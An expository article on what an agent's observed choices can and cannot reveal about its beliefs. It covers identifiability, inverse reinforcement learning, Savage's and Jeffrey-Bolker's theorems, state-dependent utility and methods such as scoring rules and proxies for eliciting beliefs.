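# What an agent's policy can and cannot reveal about its beliefs about the world

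## Policies, beliefs and what it means to recover a belief

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. An observer can often see what an agent does but not how it decides. Economists, who infer people's expectations from their choices, study whether such an observer can work out what the agent believes about the world. So do researchers who study animal minds and, more recently, those who study AI systems.

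The same action can be explained by opposite beliefs if they are paired with different desires. A person who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain, or she may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in the essay *Belief, Desire, and Action*, also uses an umbrella to show that action requires both a belief and a desire. Wanting to stay dry will not make anyone take an umbrella unless they believe that umbrellas keep people dry, and that belief will not make them take one unless they want to stay dry. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, concludes that people who study animals can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if they already know what it thinks, and vice versa.

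Suppose carrying the umbrella annoys her by 1 unit, getting wet annoys her by *w* units, and she gives rain a probability of *p*. She does best to carry the umbrella whenever *p* × *w* is more than 1. She would carry it with *p* = 0.8 and *w* = 2, which gives 1.6, and also with *p* = 0.1 and *w* = 20, which gives 2. If she carries it, we can infer that the product is above 1, but the only value of *p* we can rule out is zero, because a strong enough dislike of getting wet can make up for any small probability.

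### Policy, utility and regret

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history of observations and actions. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey at eight" is part of a policy. The whole policy would also cover situations that never occur, such as a snowy morning in July.

Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. When outcomes arrive step by step, researchers usually speak of reward and add a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The textbook agent has a world model, which describes how the world responds to actions, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The probabilities used to calculate expected utility come from the agent's own world model, called its subjective model, which may be false.

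Real agents do not always pick the best action, so an observer also has to assume how preferences turn into behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers an agent's reward from its policy, researchers call this assumption the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several, including optimality, where the agent always takes the best action, and Boltzmann rationality, where it takes better actions more often but does not always take the best.

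Regret is the shortfall of an agent's performance from the best possible. If the best policy would deliver 80 parcels out of 100 and the agent delivers 60, its regret is 20 parcels, or a quarter of the best. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the fractional version. Regret depends on what happens in the actual environment, while the agent maximises expected utility according to its subjective model. An agent with a bad model can therefore make the best choices according to that model and still have high regret.

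### Beliefs about states, actions and causes

An agent has several kinds of belief about the world. The woman with the umbrella has beliefs about the present state, such as whether it is already raining at her destination. She has beliefs about how her actions change the world, such as how likely she is to stay dry if she walks under an umbrella. She also has beliefs about what causes what. Her neighbours' umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but she knows that taking them away would not keep the street dry.

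*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, represents an agent's belief about the present state separately from its belief about what actions do. The belief about the present state is a probability distribution over states the agent cannot see directly, and it changes with each observation. The belief about actions is a set of transition probabilities, each the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. In the simplest treatment, these probabilities stay fixed. An agent can be right about one and wrong about the other, as when someone knows that it is pouring but wrongly believes that her umbrella will keep her dry.

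Causal beliefs cover more than transition probabilities do, including the effects of changes that the agent did not make. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows that treatment 0 brings a good outcome in 40% of patients and treatment 1 in 60%, and it knows exactly how often each outcome occurs together with each level of blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that agree on all these figures but differ on what happens if patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In the first model, treatment 0 then works for 20% of patients and treatment 1 for 80%. In the second, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The AI could hold either model and its behaviour so far would be the same.

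### The true environment, the as-if belief and the inner representation

People who try to recover a world model from behaviour may be looking for the true environment, an as-if belief, or something the agent represents internally. Levine's example of a false belief shows how these differ. A drone is supposed to deliver a pizza, but its map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. In the true environment, there is a highway at that spot. The as-if belief is the one that rationalises the behaviour. If the drone's goal is to deliver pizza, that is the belief that the customer is there. The inner representation is whatever the drone's software stores, in this case a map with a wrong label, which an engineer could find by opening the file.

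Other drones could behave identically. One might have no map, only a trained network that turns camera images into motor commands and lands the drone wherever the original would land. The same as-if belief fits this drone because it has the same policy, but there may be nothing inside it that corresponds to a label on a map. Another drone might have a correct map and the goal of blocking traffic. An observer who assumes it is a delivery drone will wrongly conclude that it is mistaken about the highway.

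The assumptions an observer needs depend on which of these they want to recover. To learn about the true environment, the observer needs the agent to be competent. If a drone reaches the right doors all over a city with low regret, its policy fits the city's layout, and an observer can learn about the city from that policy. To recover an as-if belief, which can be true or false, the observer needs a behavioural model and an assumption about the agent's utility. To recover the agent's inner representation, the observer needs evidence about its internal mechanism. Levine says explicitly that a causal model extracted from an agent's competent responses does not show how the agent represents that model, or whether it represents it at all. Bellot and colleagues take the same view of a bear that hibernates as if it believes that low temperatures cause food scarcity. This description helps people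 predict what bears will do as the climate changes, without implying anything about what goes on in the bear's head.

Some common assumptions link an agent's subjective model to the true environment. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's subjective probabilities equal the actual ones. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "grounded" in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects there. Either assumption lets an observer who has studied the environment infer the agent's beliefs about it. Neither assumption holds for the drone with the mislabelled map.

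### Identifiability, with a worked example

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) sets out econometric terms that can describe how much behaviour can reveal in principle. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available type, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Two models are observationally equivalent if even unlimited data of that type could not tell them apart. The identified set contains all the models consistent with the data and the assumptions. Identification is partial when this set has more than one member but is smaller than the full range of possibilities.

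Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, works through a case small enough to check by hand. In the ultimatum game a proposer offers another player a share of a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, both get nothing. Take the sum to be $12, and suppose that proposers have one of two utilities and one of three beliefs. Selfish proposers care only about their own payoff. Fair ones care about the product of the two payoffs. On belief A, the chance of acceptance climbs from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of $6. On belief B it climbs from zero to 100% over the same range. On belief C it starts from zero and reaches 100% only when the proposer gives away the whole $12. These are the offers that maximise expected utility:

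| | Belief A | Belief B | Belief C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Fair | $6 | $6 | $8 |

An offer of $3 identifies the proposer as selfish with belief A, and an offer of $8 also identifies a single type. But an offer of $6 could come from any of four types. These four are observationally equivalent and make up the identified set, which includes both utilities and all three beliefs. Experimental economists have often taken the even split as evidence of a taste for fairness, but in this example two of the three selfish types also offer it. If we knew from other evidence that the proposer was selfish, an offer of $6 would rule out belief A but leave both B and C possible.

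The set depends on the assumptions as much as on the data, and it would grow if more than six types of proposer were possible. In decisions that unfold over time the possibilities are far more numerous. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a policy has only one combination of reward, transition probabilities and discount factor behind it, and answer that without further restrictions it does not. Part of the reason is plain from counting. With 10 states and 3 actions, a policy consists of 20 free numbers, since the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. By Rawat and Rust's count the structure behind it has 321: one discount factor, 20 rewards and 300 transition probabilities. (Thirty of the 300 are redundant, because each set of transition probabilities must add up to one as well. That hardly closes the gap.)

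### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Longer observation does not shrink the identified set. Manski (2026) explains why in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, using a distinction that the economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised in 1949. Statistical imprecision comes from having a finite sample, and it fades as the sample grows. To isolate the uncertainty that remains, Koopmans imagined an investigator who already knew the exact probability distribution of the observations, and asked what that investigator still could not work out.

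Missing answers in a survey are the simplest case. Suppose that a fifth of the population never replies, and that half of those who do reply say yes. The true share of yes is then between 40% and 60%, depending on how the people who never reply would have answered. Sending out ten times as many questionnaires gives better estimates of these two fractions, but it doesn't narrow the range, because a fifth of the population still never replies.

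The same is true of choices. An observer who sees her take the umbrella on a thousand identical mornings learns only that *p* × *w* is above 1. The observer can find the exact product by increasing the burden of carrying the umbrella until she leaves it at home. If she does so when the burden reaches 1.6, she could still believe the probability of rain is 0.8 and mildly dislike getting wet, or believe it is 0.1 and dislike getting wet eight times as much.

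A thousand offers of $6 are likewise consistent with the same four proposers. Doubling the sum to $24 doesn't help either, because it doubles every offer in the table. Restricting the permitted offers to $4 and $9 separates the two remaining selfish proposers, who choose $4, from the two fair ones, who choose $9. But no menu of offers can separate the selfish proposer with belief B, who is certain that the other player will accept $6, from the one with belief C, who gives it even odds, because both prefer whichever offer is closer to $6. An observer can separate them by letting them take a sure $4 instead of playing. The proposer with belief B expects to make $6 from the game and plays, while the one with belief C expects $3 and takes the $4.

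Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, states as a general rule that larger samples sharpen the inferences a researcher can already make, while new kinds of inference require new knowledge or a new way of collecting data. The sure $4 is an example of a new way of collecting data about beliefs.

### What an observer might have seen

The data on an agent's behaviour come in several kinds, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

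1. One trajectory, the record of what the agent observed and did on a single run. It contains nothing about histories that did not arise. Two accounts of the agent may agree on everything in the record and disagree about all the rest, and further study of the record cannot decide between them.

2. A whole policy for one goal. Here the observer knows what the agent would do after every history, including those that never occur. Rawat and Rust pose their question at this level.

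3. Policies for many goals. A goal-conditioned policy takes a stated goal as an input, so the observer can set one goal after another and watch what changes. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is good at its job, its choice indicates which of the two is likelier to succeed, and theorems that extract transition probabilities from a policy build on choices of this sort.

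4. Policies under many changes to the environment. Levine imagines somebody wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the room gets colder, the thermostat calls for more, and the room gets colder still. An agent that kept succeeding through many such rewirings would have to respond to which mechanism does what, and its responses would show an observer something about causes.

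5. A preference ranking over all conceivable acts. An act in this sense is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world, however fanciful, such as "a holiday if it rains and a broken leg if it does not". The observer knows how the agent would choose between any two.

The order is approximate in places because policies for many goals in one environment do not include policies for one goal in many environments, or vice versa. Which set is more useful depends on whether the observer wants to recover transition probabilities or causal beliefs.

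In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a utility function and a set of probabilities from a person's preference ranking over all conceivable acts, provided that the ranking satisfies certain axioms. Nobody has ever had such a ranking. Manski's *Measuring Expectations* calls it a thought experiment, and notes that researchers rarely see one person choose repeatedly from different menus, let alone from every possible menu. Manski also points out that the axioms don't restrict what the probabilities are, so a person could satisfy all of them and still be wrong every day about whether it will rain.

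## Why betting choices do not separate belief from utility

Suppose an observer did have Savage's full ranking, and so knew which of any two conceivable acts a person would choose. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability between the 1920s and the 1950s, all expected such choices to reveal how likely she thinks things are. De Finetti wrote in 1937 that the terms on which someone will bet on an event show the probability she gives it. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) explains why the full ranking does not reveal these probabilities on its own. The ranking fits almost any set of probabilities unless the observer also assumes something about the person's utility, and no choice between bets can confirm that assumption.

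### What Savage proved

Savage proved that if a person's ranking of acts satisfies his axioms, there is a probability *p* for each state of the world and a utility *u* for each prize such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. For an act *f*, which gives the prize *f*(*s*) in state *s*, the expected utility is

Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over all the states.

The theorem implies that only one set of probabilities represents the ranking in this way. The utilities are also unique except for their scale and zero point, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Savage's version requires infinitely many states, but close variants allow a finite number, so examples with two states are fair.

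The probabilities come from bets. If she would rather win $100 on a dry day than on a wet one, Savage takes her to think that dry weather is more likely. To measure her probability, the observer can offer her another bet, which pays the same $100 if a spun wheel with 100 equal sectors stops on one of the sectors she has bet on. If she is indifferent between betting on dry weather and betting on 75 of the sectors, her probability of dry weather is 75%.

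Two of the axioms, P3 and P4, keep such inferences consistent. P3 requires, roughly, that if she prefers one prize to another outright, she also prefers it when she would receive either prize only if a particular event occurs. P4 requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she prefers to bet on. If she would rather bet on dry weather than on rain for $100, she must make the same choice for $10.

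In Savage's formula, *u* depends only on the prize, so $100 is equally good whether it rains or not. Economists call this state-independent utility. But a bettor who enjoys money more on dry days, perhaps because she can spend it on a picnic, may prefer to bet on dry weather even if she doesn't think it is more likely than rain.

### Changing the beliefs without changing the choices

Now let the worth of a prize vary with the state, and write *u*(*s*, *x*) for the utility of prize *x* in state *s*. The expected utility of an act is then the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *x*), where *x* is whatever prize the act gives in *s*. Pick any positive number *c*(*s*) for each state and make these changes:

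1. Multiply each probability *p*(*s*) by *c*(*s*).
2. Divide the results by their total, *K*, so that they add up to one again. The new probabilities are *q*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) × *c*(*s*) / *K*.
3. Divide the utilities in each state by the same number, so that the new utilities are *v*(*s*, *x*) = *u*(*s*, *x*) / *c*(*s*).

When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, *c*(*s*) cancels and leaves *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *x*) / *K*. Since *K* is the same for every act, each act's expected utility is divided by the same number, and the person ranks all acts as before.

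For example, suppose she gives rain and dry weather equal chances, and a dollar is worth 3 units to her when it is dry and 1 when it rains. Compare her with someone who thinks dry weather has a 75% chance and values a dollar at 1 unit in either case. These are their expected utilities for several bets:

| Bet | Belief 50/50, money worth three times as much when dry | Belief 25% rain, 75% dry, money worth the same in both |
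|---|---|---|
| $100 if dry | 150 | 75 |
| $250 if it rains | 125 | 62.5 |
| $300 if it rains | 150 | 75 |
| $100 in any weather | 200 | 100 |

Each number in the right-hand column is half the number beside it, so the two people would agree about every bet. Both prefer $100 on dry weather to $250 on rain, and both become indifferent when the prize for rain reaches $300. In the umbrella example, a higher chance of rain could similarly offset a weaker dislike of getting wet, but here the observer can't separate belief from utility even if they know what a person would choose from every possible menu.

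Savage's proof is correct. In this example, 25/75 is the only set of probabilities that represents the choices with a state-independent utility. But the woman who believes 50/50 makes the same choices, so the theorem assigns her 25/75 as well.

Since the numbers *c*(*s*) can be anything positive, an observer can attribute to the agent any set of probabilities that gives every state a nonzero probability. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that an observer could attribute the same beliefs, such as an equal probability for every state, to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently they bet. The observer would then explain all the differences in their bets by differences in their utilities.

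The observer can learn much more about her desires than about her beliefs. Dividing all the utilities in a state by the same number does not change how she ranks the prizes within that state, or how much risk she will take with money there. Baccelli notes that most decision theorists want only these two things from a measure of utility. But the observer cannot compare utilities between states, such as how much better it is for her to win $100 on a dry day than on a wet one, and they would need that comparison to work out her beliefs.

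Watching an agent learn does not separate her beliefs from her utilities either. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) considers an observer who has two rival sets of probabilities for the same agent, each with matching utilities, and updates both by Bayes' rule when the agent learns that an event has happened. The updated probabilities still differ, but combined with their utilities they still imply the same choices. Within each set, Bayes' rule removes the states the agent can now rule out and scales up the rest by a common factor, so the utilities still compensate for the difference in probabilities.

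Ramsey tried to avoid this problem by starting from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one that a person does not care about in itself. If she is indifferent between winning a prize when the proposition is true and winning it when it is false, its probability is one half, and the observer can measure other probabilities against it. Baccelli replies that her indifference does not establish this, because the proposition might have a probability of one third while the prize is worth twice as much to her if it is true. The observer can rule this out by assuming that she does not care whether the proposition is true, but the bets were supposed to show that.

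### Two currencies and a sick husband

The assumption that money is equally good in every state becomes questionable when there are two kinds of money. Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld imagine two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state of the world. A unit of the second currency is worth half a unit of the first in state 1 and two units of the first in state 2.

A person might be indifferent between winning one unit of the first currency in state 1 and winning one unit of it in state 2. An observer who assumes that she values the first currency equally in both states will conclude that she gives each state a 50% chance. If the bets were in the second currency, she would be indifferent between winning four units in state 1 and winning one unit in state 2, because each prize is worth two units of the first currency. (This assumes that the stakes are small enough for utility to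 be proportional to money.) An observer who assumes that she values the second currency equally in both states will therefore conclude that she thinks state 2 is four times as likely as state 1, which gives it an 80% chance. Her beliefs are the same in both sets of bets, and both observers have assumed state-independent utility.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a more personal example, adapted from one that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and may recover within a year. His wife loves him, and extra money would mean more to her if he were well enough to enjoy life with her. An observer offers her an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and finds that she is indifferent between buying it and not.

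If he recovers, the policy costs her $10,000. If he does not, it leaves her $90,000 better off. She is indifferent when these balance, that is, when her probability of recovery times 10 times the worth of a dollar in that case equals her probability of paralysis times 90 times the worth of a dollar in that case. Her belief therefore depends on how much more a dollar is worth to her if he recovers:

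| Worth of a dollar if he recovers, compared with its worth if he does not | Her probability that he recovers |
|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| 3 times as much | 75% |
| 9 times as much | 50% |
| 81 times as much | 10% |

An observer who assumes state-independent utility will choose the top row and report that she is very hopeful. The bottom row is extreme, since few people value a dollar 81 times as much in one situation as in another. But a factor of three is plausible, and it lowers the probability inferred for her from 90% to 75%.

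Asking her for a probability and paying her for accuracy does not avoid the problem. Economists and psychologists often use the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Someone who wants only to maximise expected money does best by reporting her true probability. The wife does best by first multiplying her true odds of recovery by the value to her of a dollar if he recovers, divided by its value if he doesn't. If she believes recovery has a 10% chance, her odds are 1 to 9, and a factor of 81 turns them into 9 to 1, so she reports 90%. The scoring rule leads to the same wrong answer as the insurance policy because each possible report is a bet, with one payment if he recovers and another if he doesn't. Tsakas shows that nearly all the common methods of paying people to state their beliefs have the same problem.

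Her desperate wish for him to recover doesn't by itself stop her bets from revealing her beliefs. If his recovery added a million units to her utility but an extra dollar were worth the same to her either way, the wish wouldn't affect her bets, because no bet changes whether she gets the million units. Bets become misleading only when the state affects what the prizes are worth, which can happen without any emotion. For example, a professional investor may already hold shares that will pay off in one state. If her attitude to risk depends on how rich she is, those shares affect which bets she takes, and an observer who doesn't know about them will infer the wrong beliefs from her bets.

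### What Savage's axioms rule out

Someone might hope that Savage's axioms rule these cases out, since P3 and P4 both restrict how preferences can vary with the state. They do rule out some. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, distinguishes four types with a running example. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She would like to know what he thinks of her chances, and asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets. If she lives, *x* dollars are worth *x* units to him. If she dies, their worth depends on how he takes it:

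| Mr Smith if she dies | Worth of *x* dollars if she dies | His belief that the operation succeeds | What his bets suggest | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | No consistent order of likelihood | P4 |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 2/3 | Failure is less likely than the impossible | P3 |
| Devastated | The same for any *x* | 1/2 | Failure has no chance at all | None |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | Success has a chance of 2/3 | None |

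The cautious husband becomes more averse to risk if he is widowed. He can bet either on the operation failing, which he thinks has a 50% chance, or on a narrower event that he thinks has a 10% chance and can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a $100 prize, the bet on failure is worth 5 units to him and the bet on the narrower event is worth 10. With a $9 prize, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he switches to betting on failure. An observer who infers likelihood from his bets will contradict herself, because she will conclude that the narrower event is more likely than failure at one prize and less likely at the other. Karni and Schmeidler find the same pattern in a person buying life insurance who is more averse to risk with the money he leaves at death than with the money he has while alive.

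The ascetic husband would give up worldly things if his wife died, and money would then be a burden to him. He still prefers a certain $1 to nothing, since he expects her to live. But he would rather bet on something impossible, which leaves him with nothing, than win $1 if the operation fails. Karni and Schmeidler give a more ordinary example of preferences that violate P3. Someone strolling in the park may prefer to have an umbrella if it rains and not to have one if it is sunny.

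If his wife died, Mr Smith would be too devastated to care about money, so he won't give up a cent for a bet that pays a fortune if she dies. Savage calls an event null if the prizes attached to it make no difference to a person's choices, and gives every null event a probability of zero. Mr Smith ignores the prizes because he would have no use for them, but his choices would be the same if he were certain that his wife would live.

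If the operation failed, the downhearted husband would enjoy everything half as much. He satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and he bets as if the operation had a two-thirds chance of success, although he believes the chance is one half. This is the same rescaling as in the weather example. P3 and P4 ensure that his preferences can be represented by a state-independent utility, but not that his utility is state-independent. Baccelli argues that decision theorists have often conflated these two claims.

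Without that assumption, the observer can infer very little about a person's beliefs from her full ranking. If changing the prize in some event changes her choices, she must give that event a probability above zero. If changing the prize makes no difference to her choices, the event's probability could be anything from zero up to, but not including, one. The identified set for Mr Smith's belief in success when he is downhearted therefore contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

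Baccelli's 2021 paper also lets an agent's probabilities depend on which act she chooses. Savage's formula keeps them fixed, but people sometimes think their choices affect what happens. Suppose that a bet of $100 on dry weather is worth 50 units to someone. She may give dry weather a 50% chance and value the prize at 100 units. Or she may believe, superstitiously, that placing the bet raises the chance to 80%, but enjoy winnings from such a bet less, so that the prize is worth only 62.5 units to her. If differences like these cancel for every act, her ranking still satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and an observer cannot tell from it that she is superstitious.

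Savage's answer to cases like Mr Smith's was to describe the prizes more fully. The $50 prize becomes either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and nobody expects the second to be as good as the first. However, Savage's method needs the person to rank acts that give the same prize in every state. With the fuller descriptions, one of these acts gives "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Baccelli objects that such acts are impossible, and that the fuller descriptions leave no way to express state-dependent utility, which insurance economists routinely use when they assume that money's value to people depends on their health.

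### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey assigned both probability and desirability to propositions, such as "it is dry and I win $100", rather than treating prizes separately. A person ranks propositions by which she would rather learn to be true. Because a proposition can cover both the weather and the money, the theory doesn't require $100 to be equally good in all weather.

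The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, explains its main axiom, called Averaging. If two propositions cannot both be true and an agent prefers one to the other, she must rank "one or the other" between them. Under the theorem, the desirability of "one or the other" is the average of the two propositions' desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities.

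Her ranking still does not fix her probabilities. Set the desirability scale so that a proposition she already knows to be true, which is no news to her, has a desirability of zero. Write *P*(*A*) for the probability of a proposition and *D*(*A*) for its desirability, and choose a number *λ* small enough for 1 + *λD*(*A*) to be positive for every proposition. Then the following probabilities and desirabilities represent the same ranking:

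*P*′(*A*) = *P*(*A*) × (1 + *λD*(*A*))

*D*′(*A*) = *D*(*A*) / (1 + *λD*(*A*))

The new probabilities still add up to one, because the average desirability over all the possibilities is zero and the added terms cancel out. Probability times desirability is the same as before, so the rule for averages still holds. And *D*′ increases whenever *D* does, which keeps the ranking in order. (In the general version, which also allows for a change of scale and origin, the new desirability is a ratio of two linear functions of the old one. Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation.)

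Suppose that tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and take *λ* = 1/4:

| Proposition | *P* | *D* | *P*′ | *D*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 25% | 2 | 37.5% | 1.33 |
| Sunny or cloudy | 75% | 0.67 | 87.5% | 0.57 |
| Cloudy | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Sunny or rainy | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Cloudy or rainy | 75% | −0.67 | 62.5% | −0.8 |
| Rainy | 25% | −2 | 12.5% | −4 |

Both columns of desirabilities rank the propositions the same way, with a tie in the middle. But on the first account she assigns rain a probability of 1/4, while on the second she assigns it 1/8 and dislikes it twice as much.

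This freedom is much narrower than in Savage's framework, where each state can have its own *c*(*s*). Here a single number, *λ*, moves all the probabilities together, each by an amount that depends on how much she likes or dislikes the proposition. In the weather example, *λ* has to lie between −1/2 and 1/2. The probability of sun can be anything between 0 and 50%, but the probability of cloud is exactly 50% whatever *λ* is. The observer can therefore only partially identify her probabilities from her ranking.

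The ranking does fix the probabilities if there is no limit to how good or how bad propositions can be, because any *λ* other than zero would then give some proposition a negative probability. Bolker makes the point geometrically in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, where the set of admissible measures has either one dimension, in which case the probabilities are unique, or two, in which case the fractional linear transformations apply. Unlimited desirability is a strong assumption, though, and a ranking of finitely many propositions cannot establish it.

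### Whether state-independent utility is a harmless convention

Karni has described state-independent utility as a convention, because it has no consequences for choice. A defender of Savage could accept this and ask why we shouldn't use the simpler of two accounts that agree about everything a person would choose.

Tsakas agrees that an observer can correctly predict every insurance policy the wife will buy by assuming that she has a 90% belief in recovery and a state-independent utility. The same goes for predicting Mr Smith's bets when he is downhearted.

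A probability inferred from bets can lead to the wrong decision when it is separated from the utility it was inferred with. Schervish and colleagues' table of losses in two currencies illustrates this. In the first currency, decision *a* loses 0.5 units in state 1 and 2 units in state 2, while decision *b* loses 1 unit in either state. In the second currency, the same losses are 1 unit in either state for *a*, and 2 and 0.5 units for *b*. The 50/50 belief that goes with the first currency gives expected losses in that currency of 1.25 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so *b* is better. The 20/80 belief that goes with the second currency gives expected losses in that currency of 1 for *a* and 0.8 for *b*, so *b* is still better. But an observer who infers the 50/50 belief from bets in the first currency and applies it to losses in the second will calculate expected losses of 1 for *a* and 1.25 for *b*,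 and wrongly choose *a*.

People who measure beliefs usually want to use them somewhere other than the bets they came from. Tsakas mentions predicting whether the wife will book a holiday for next summer. An observer who combines the 90% from her insurance choices with a guess about how much she would enjoy the trip may expect her to book it, even though she thinks her husband will probably still be paralysed. Mrs Smith has even more at stake, because she may decide whether to have the operation based on her husband's opinion. Baccelli imagines a foreigner who wants to know who will win an election and watches how a local expert bets. The expert is sure that one candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that money would mean nothing to her afterwards. She therefore won't bet on him, and the foreigner concludes that he has no chance.

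The convention can also distort research on wishful thinking. Psychologists and economists have reported that people overestimate the chances of political outcomes they favour. Suppose that two voters both give a party a 50% chance of winning, but one of them supports it and would value money more if it won. A researcher who infers beliefs from bets and assumes state-independent utility will conclude that the supporter is overconfident, even though the two voters hold the same belief.

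Simplicity is also no basis for choosing between the conventions. Assuming that the first currency is equally good in every state is as simple as assuming this of the second, but the two assumptions lead us to attribute different beliefs to the agent. Baccelli adds that simplicity is a good reason to keep a false but convenient assumption when a theory needs it. But economists do without state-independent utility elsewhere, and only inferring beliefs from bets seems to require it.

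A convention can still be useful for other purposes. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that anyone who dislikes risk will put at least a little money into a risky asset if its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. An expected return is defined only relative to a set of probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler choose these probabilities by setting the value of one extra dollar, at the person's present wealth, to 1 in every state, and they prove that Arrow's result then holds even when utility depends on the state. But these probabilities can change when the person becomes richer, even if she has learned nothing about the asset. Karni and Schmeidler say that the probabilities need not represent her beliefs.

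Savage conceded to Aumann that "the problem is serious" but was willing to live with it until something better came along. That is reasonable for many bets. If someone bets on a chess game between two strangers and has no other interest in the result, $10 is probably worth the same to her whoever wins. But the observer has to know this from some other source, because her bets would look the same if it were false.

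## Extra assumptions and data that separate belief from utility

Economists have found several ways to learn how much more a dollar is worth to someone in one state of the world than in another, or to infer her beliefs without knowing this. They disagree about whether choices alone can ever reveal her beliefs. Separating beliefs from desires also matters outside decision theory. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people don't wear them because the belts are uncomfortable, more comfortable belts will help, but if they think that only reckless drivers have accidents, the government should run an information campaign instead.

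### Scoring rules and existing stakes

Under one version of the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster receives $100 minus $100 times the square of her error. If she gives a share price a 60% chance of rising, her error is 0.4 if it rises, and she receives $84. If it falls, her error is 0.6 and she receives $64.

Suppose she believes the chance is 70%. Her expected penalty is $21 if she reports 70%, and $22 if she reports 60% or 80%. Raising her report reduces the penalty if the price rises and increases it if the price falls, and these effects balance when the odds she reports equal the odds she believes. An honest report is therefore her best one, as long as a dollar is worth the same to her whether the price rises or falls.

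If it isn't, she does best to multiply her odds by the ratio between the two values, as the wife of the paralysed man would. Existing investments can distort reports in the same way. Tsakas mentions a financial analyst whose portfolio the observer cannot see. Suppose she owns the share and will have $300,000 if it rises and $100,000 if it falls, and that the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her wealth. A dollar is then worth a third as much to her if the share rises. If she believes the chance of a rise is 50%, her odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 3, and she reports 25%. The low report works as insurance because it pays her more if the share falls.

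Some scoring rules pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money, which removes the effect of ordinary risk aversion. This doesn't solve the problem with the analyst, because the prize is worth less to her when she is richer. Tsakas describes two other solutions. The first is to estimate the hidden stakes and correct for them, but this takes a lot of data and works only if the stakes are financial. The second is to keep raising the payments. If the utility of money is bounded in each state, the observer's estimates get closer to the analyst's true beliefs as the payments grow, but the observer needs either an enormous budget or imaginary money.

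### The proxy method

Tsakas's solution is to use scoring rules only for questions where the agent's stakes make no difference. These questions are about a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is correlated with the first.

Suppose that 60% of men carry a certain gene, and that carriers are more likely to recover from the husband's disease. The gene has no other effect, and the wife doesn't know whether her husband has it. The observer asks her two questions:

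1. If he recovers, how likely is it that he carries the gene?
2. If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he carries the gene?

A scoring rule pays her for the first answer only if he recovers, and for the second only if he doesn't. She can therefore take his recovery as given when she answers the first question. However much a dollar is worth to her in that case, it is worth the same whether or not he has the gene, so she has no reason to distort her answer. The same reasoning applies to the second question.

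Suppose she answers 0.9 and 0.3. Her overall probability that he carries the gene must be an average of these two numbers, weighted by her probability *p* that he recovers and her probability 1 − *p* that he doesn't. If her overall probability is 0.6, then

0.9 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − *p*) = 0.6,

and *p* is 0.5.

The 0.6 comes from an assumption, not from her choices. Under this assumption, which Tsakas labels P2, her overall belief about the proxy equals an objective probability that everyone knows, in this case the share of men who carry the gene. Without P2, her two answers would fit any belief about his recovery, and her overall probability for the gene could be anything between 0.3 and 0.9. The observer can't find that probability by offering her bets on the gene, because they are partly bets on his recovery, in which she has a stake.

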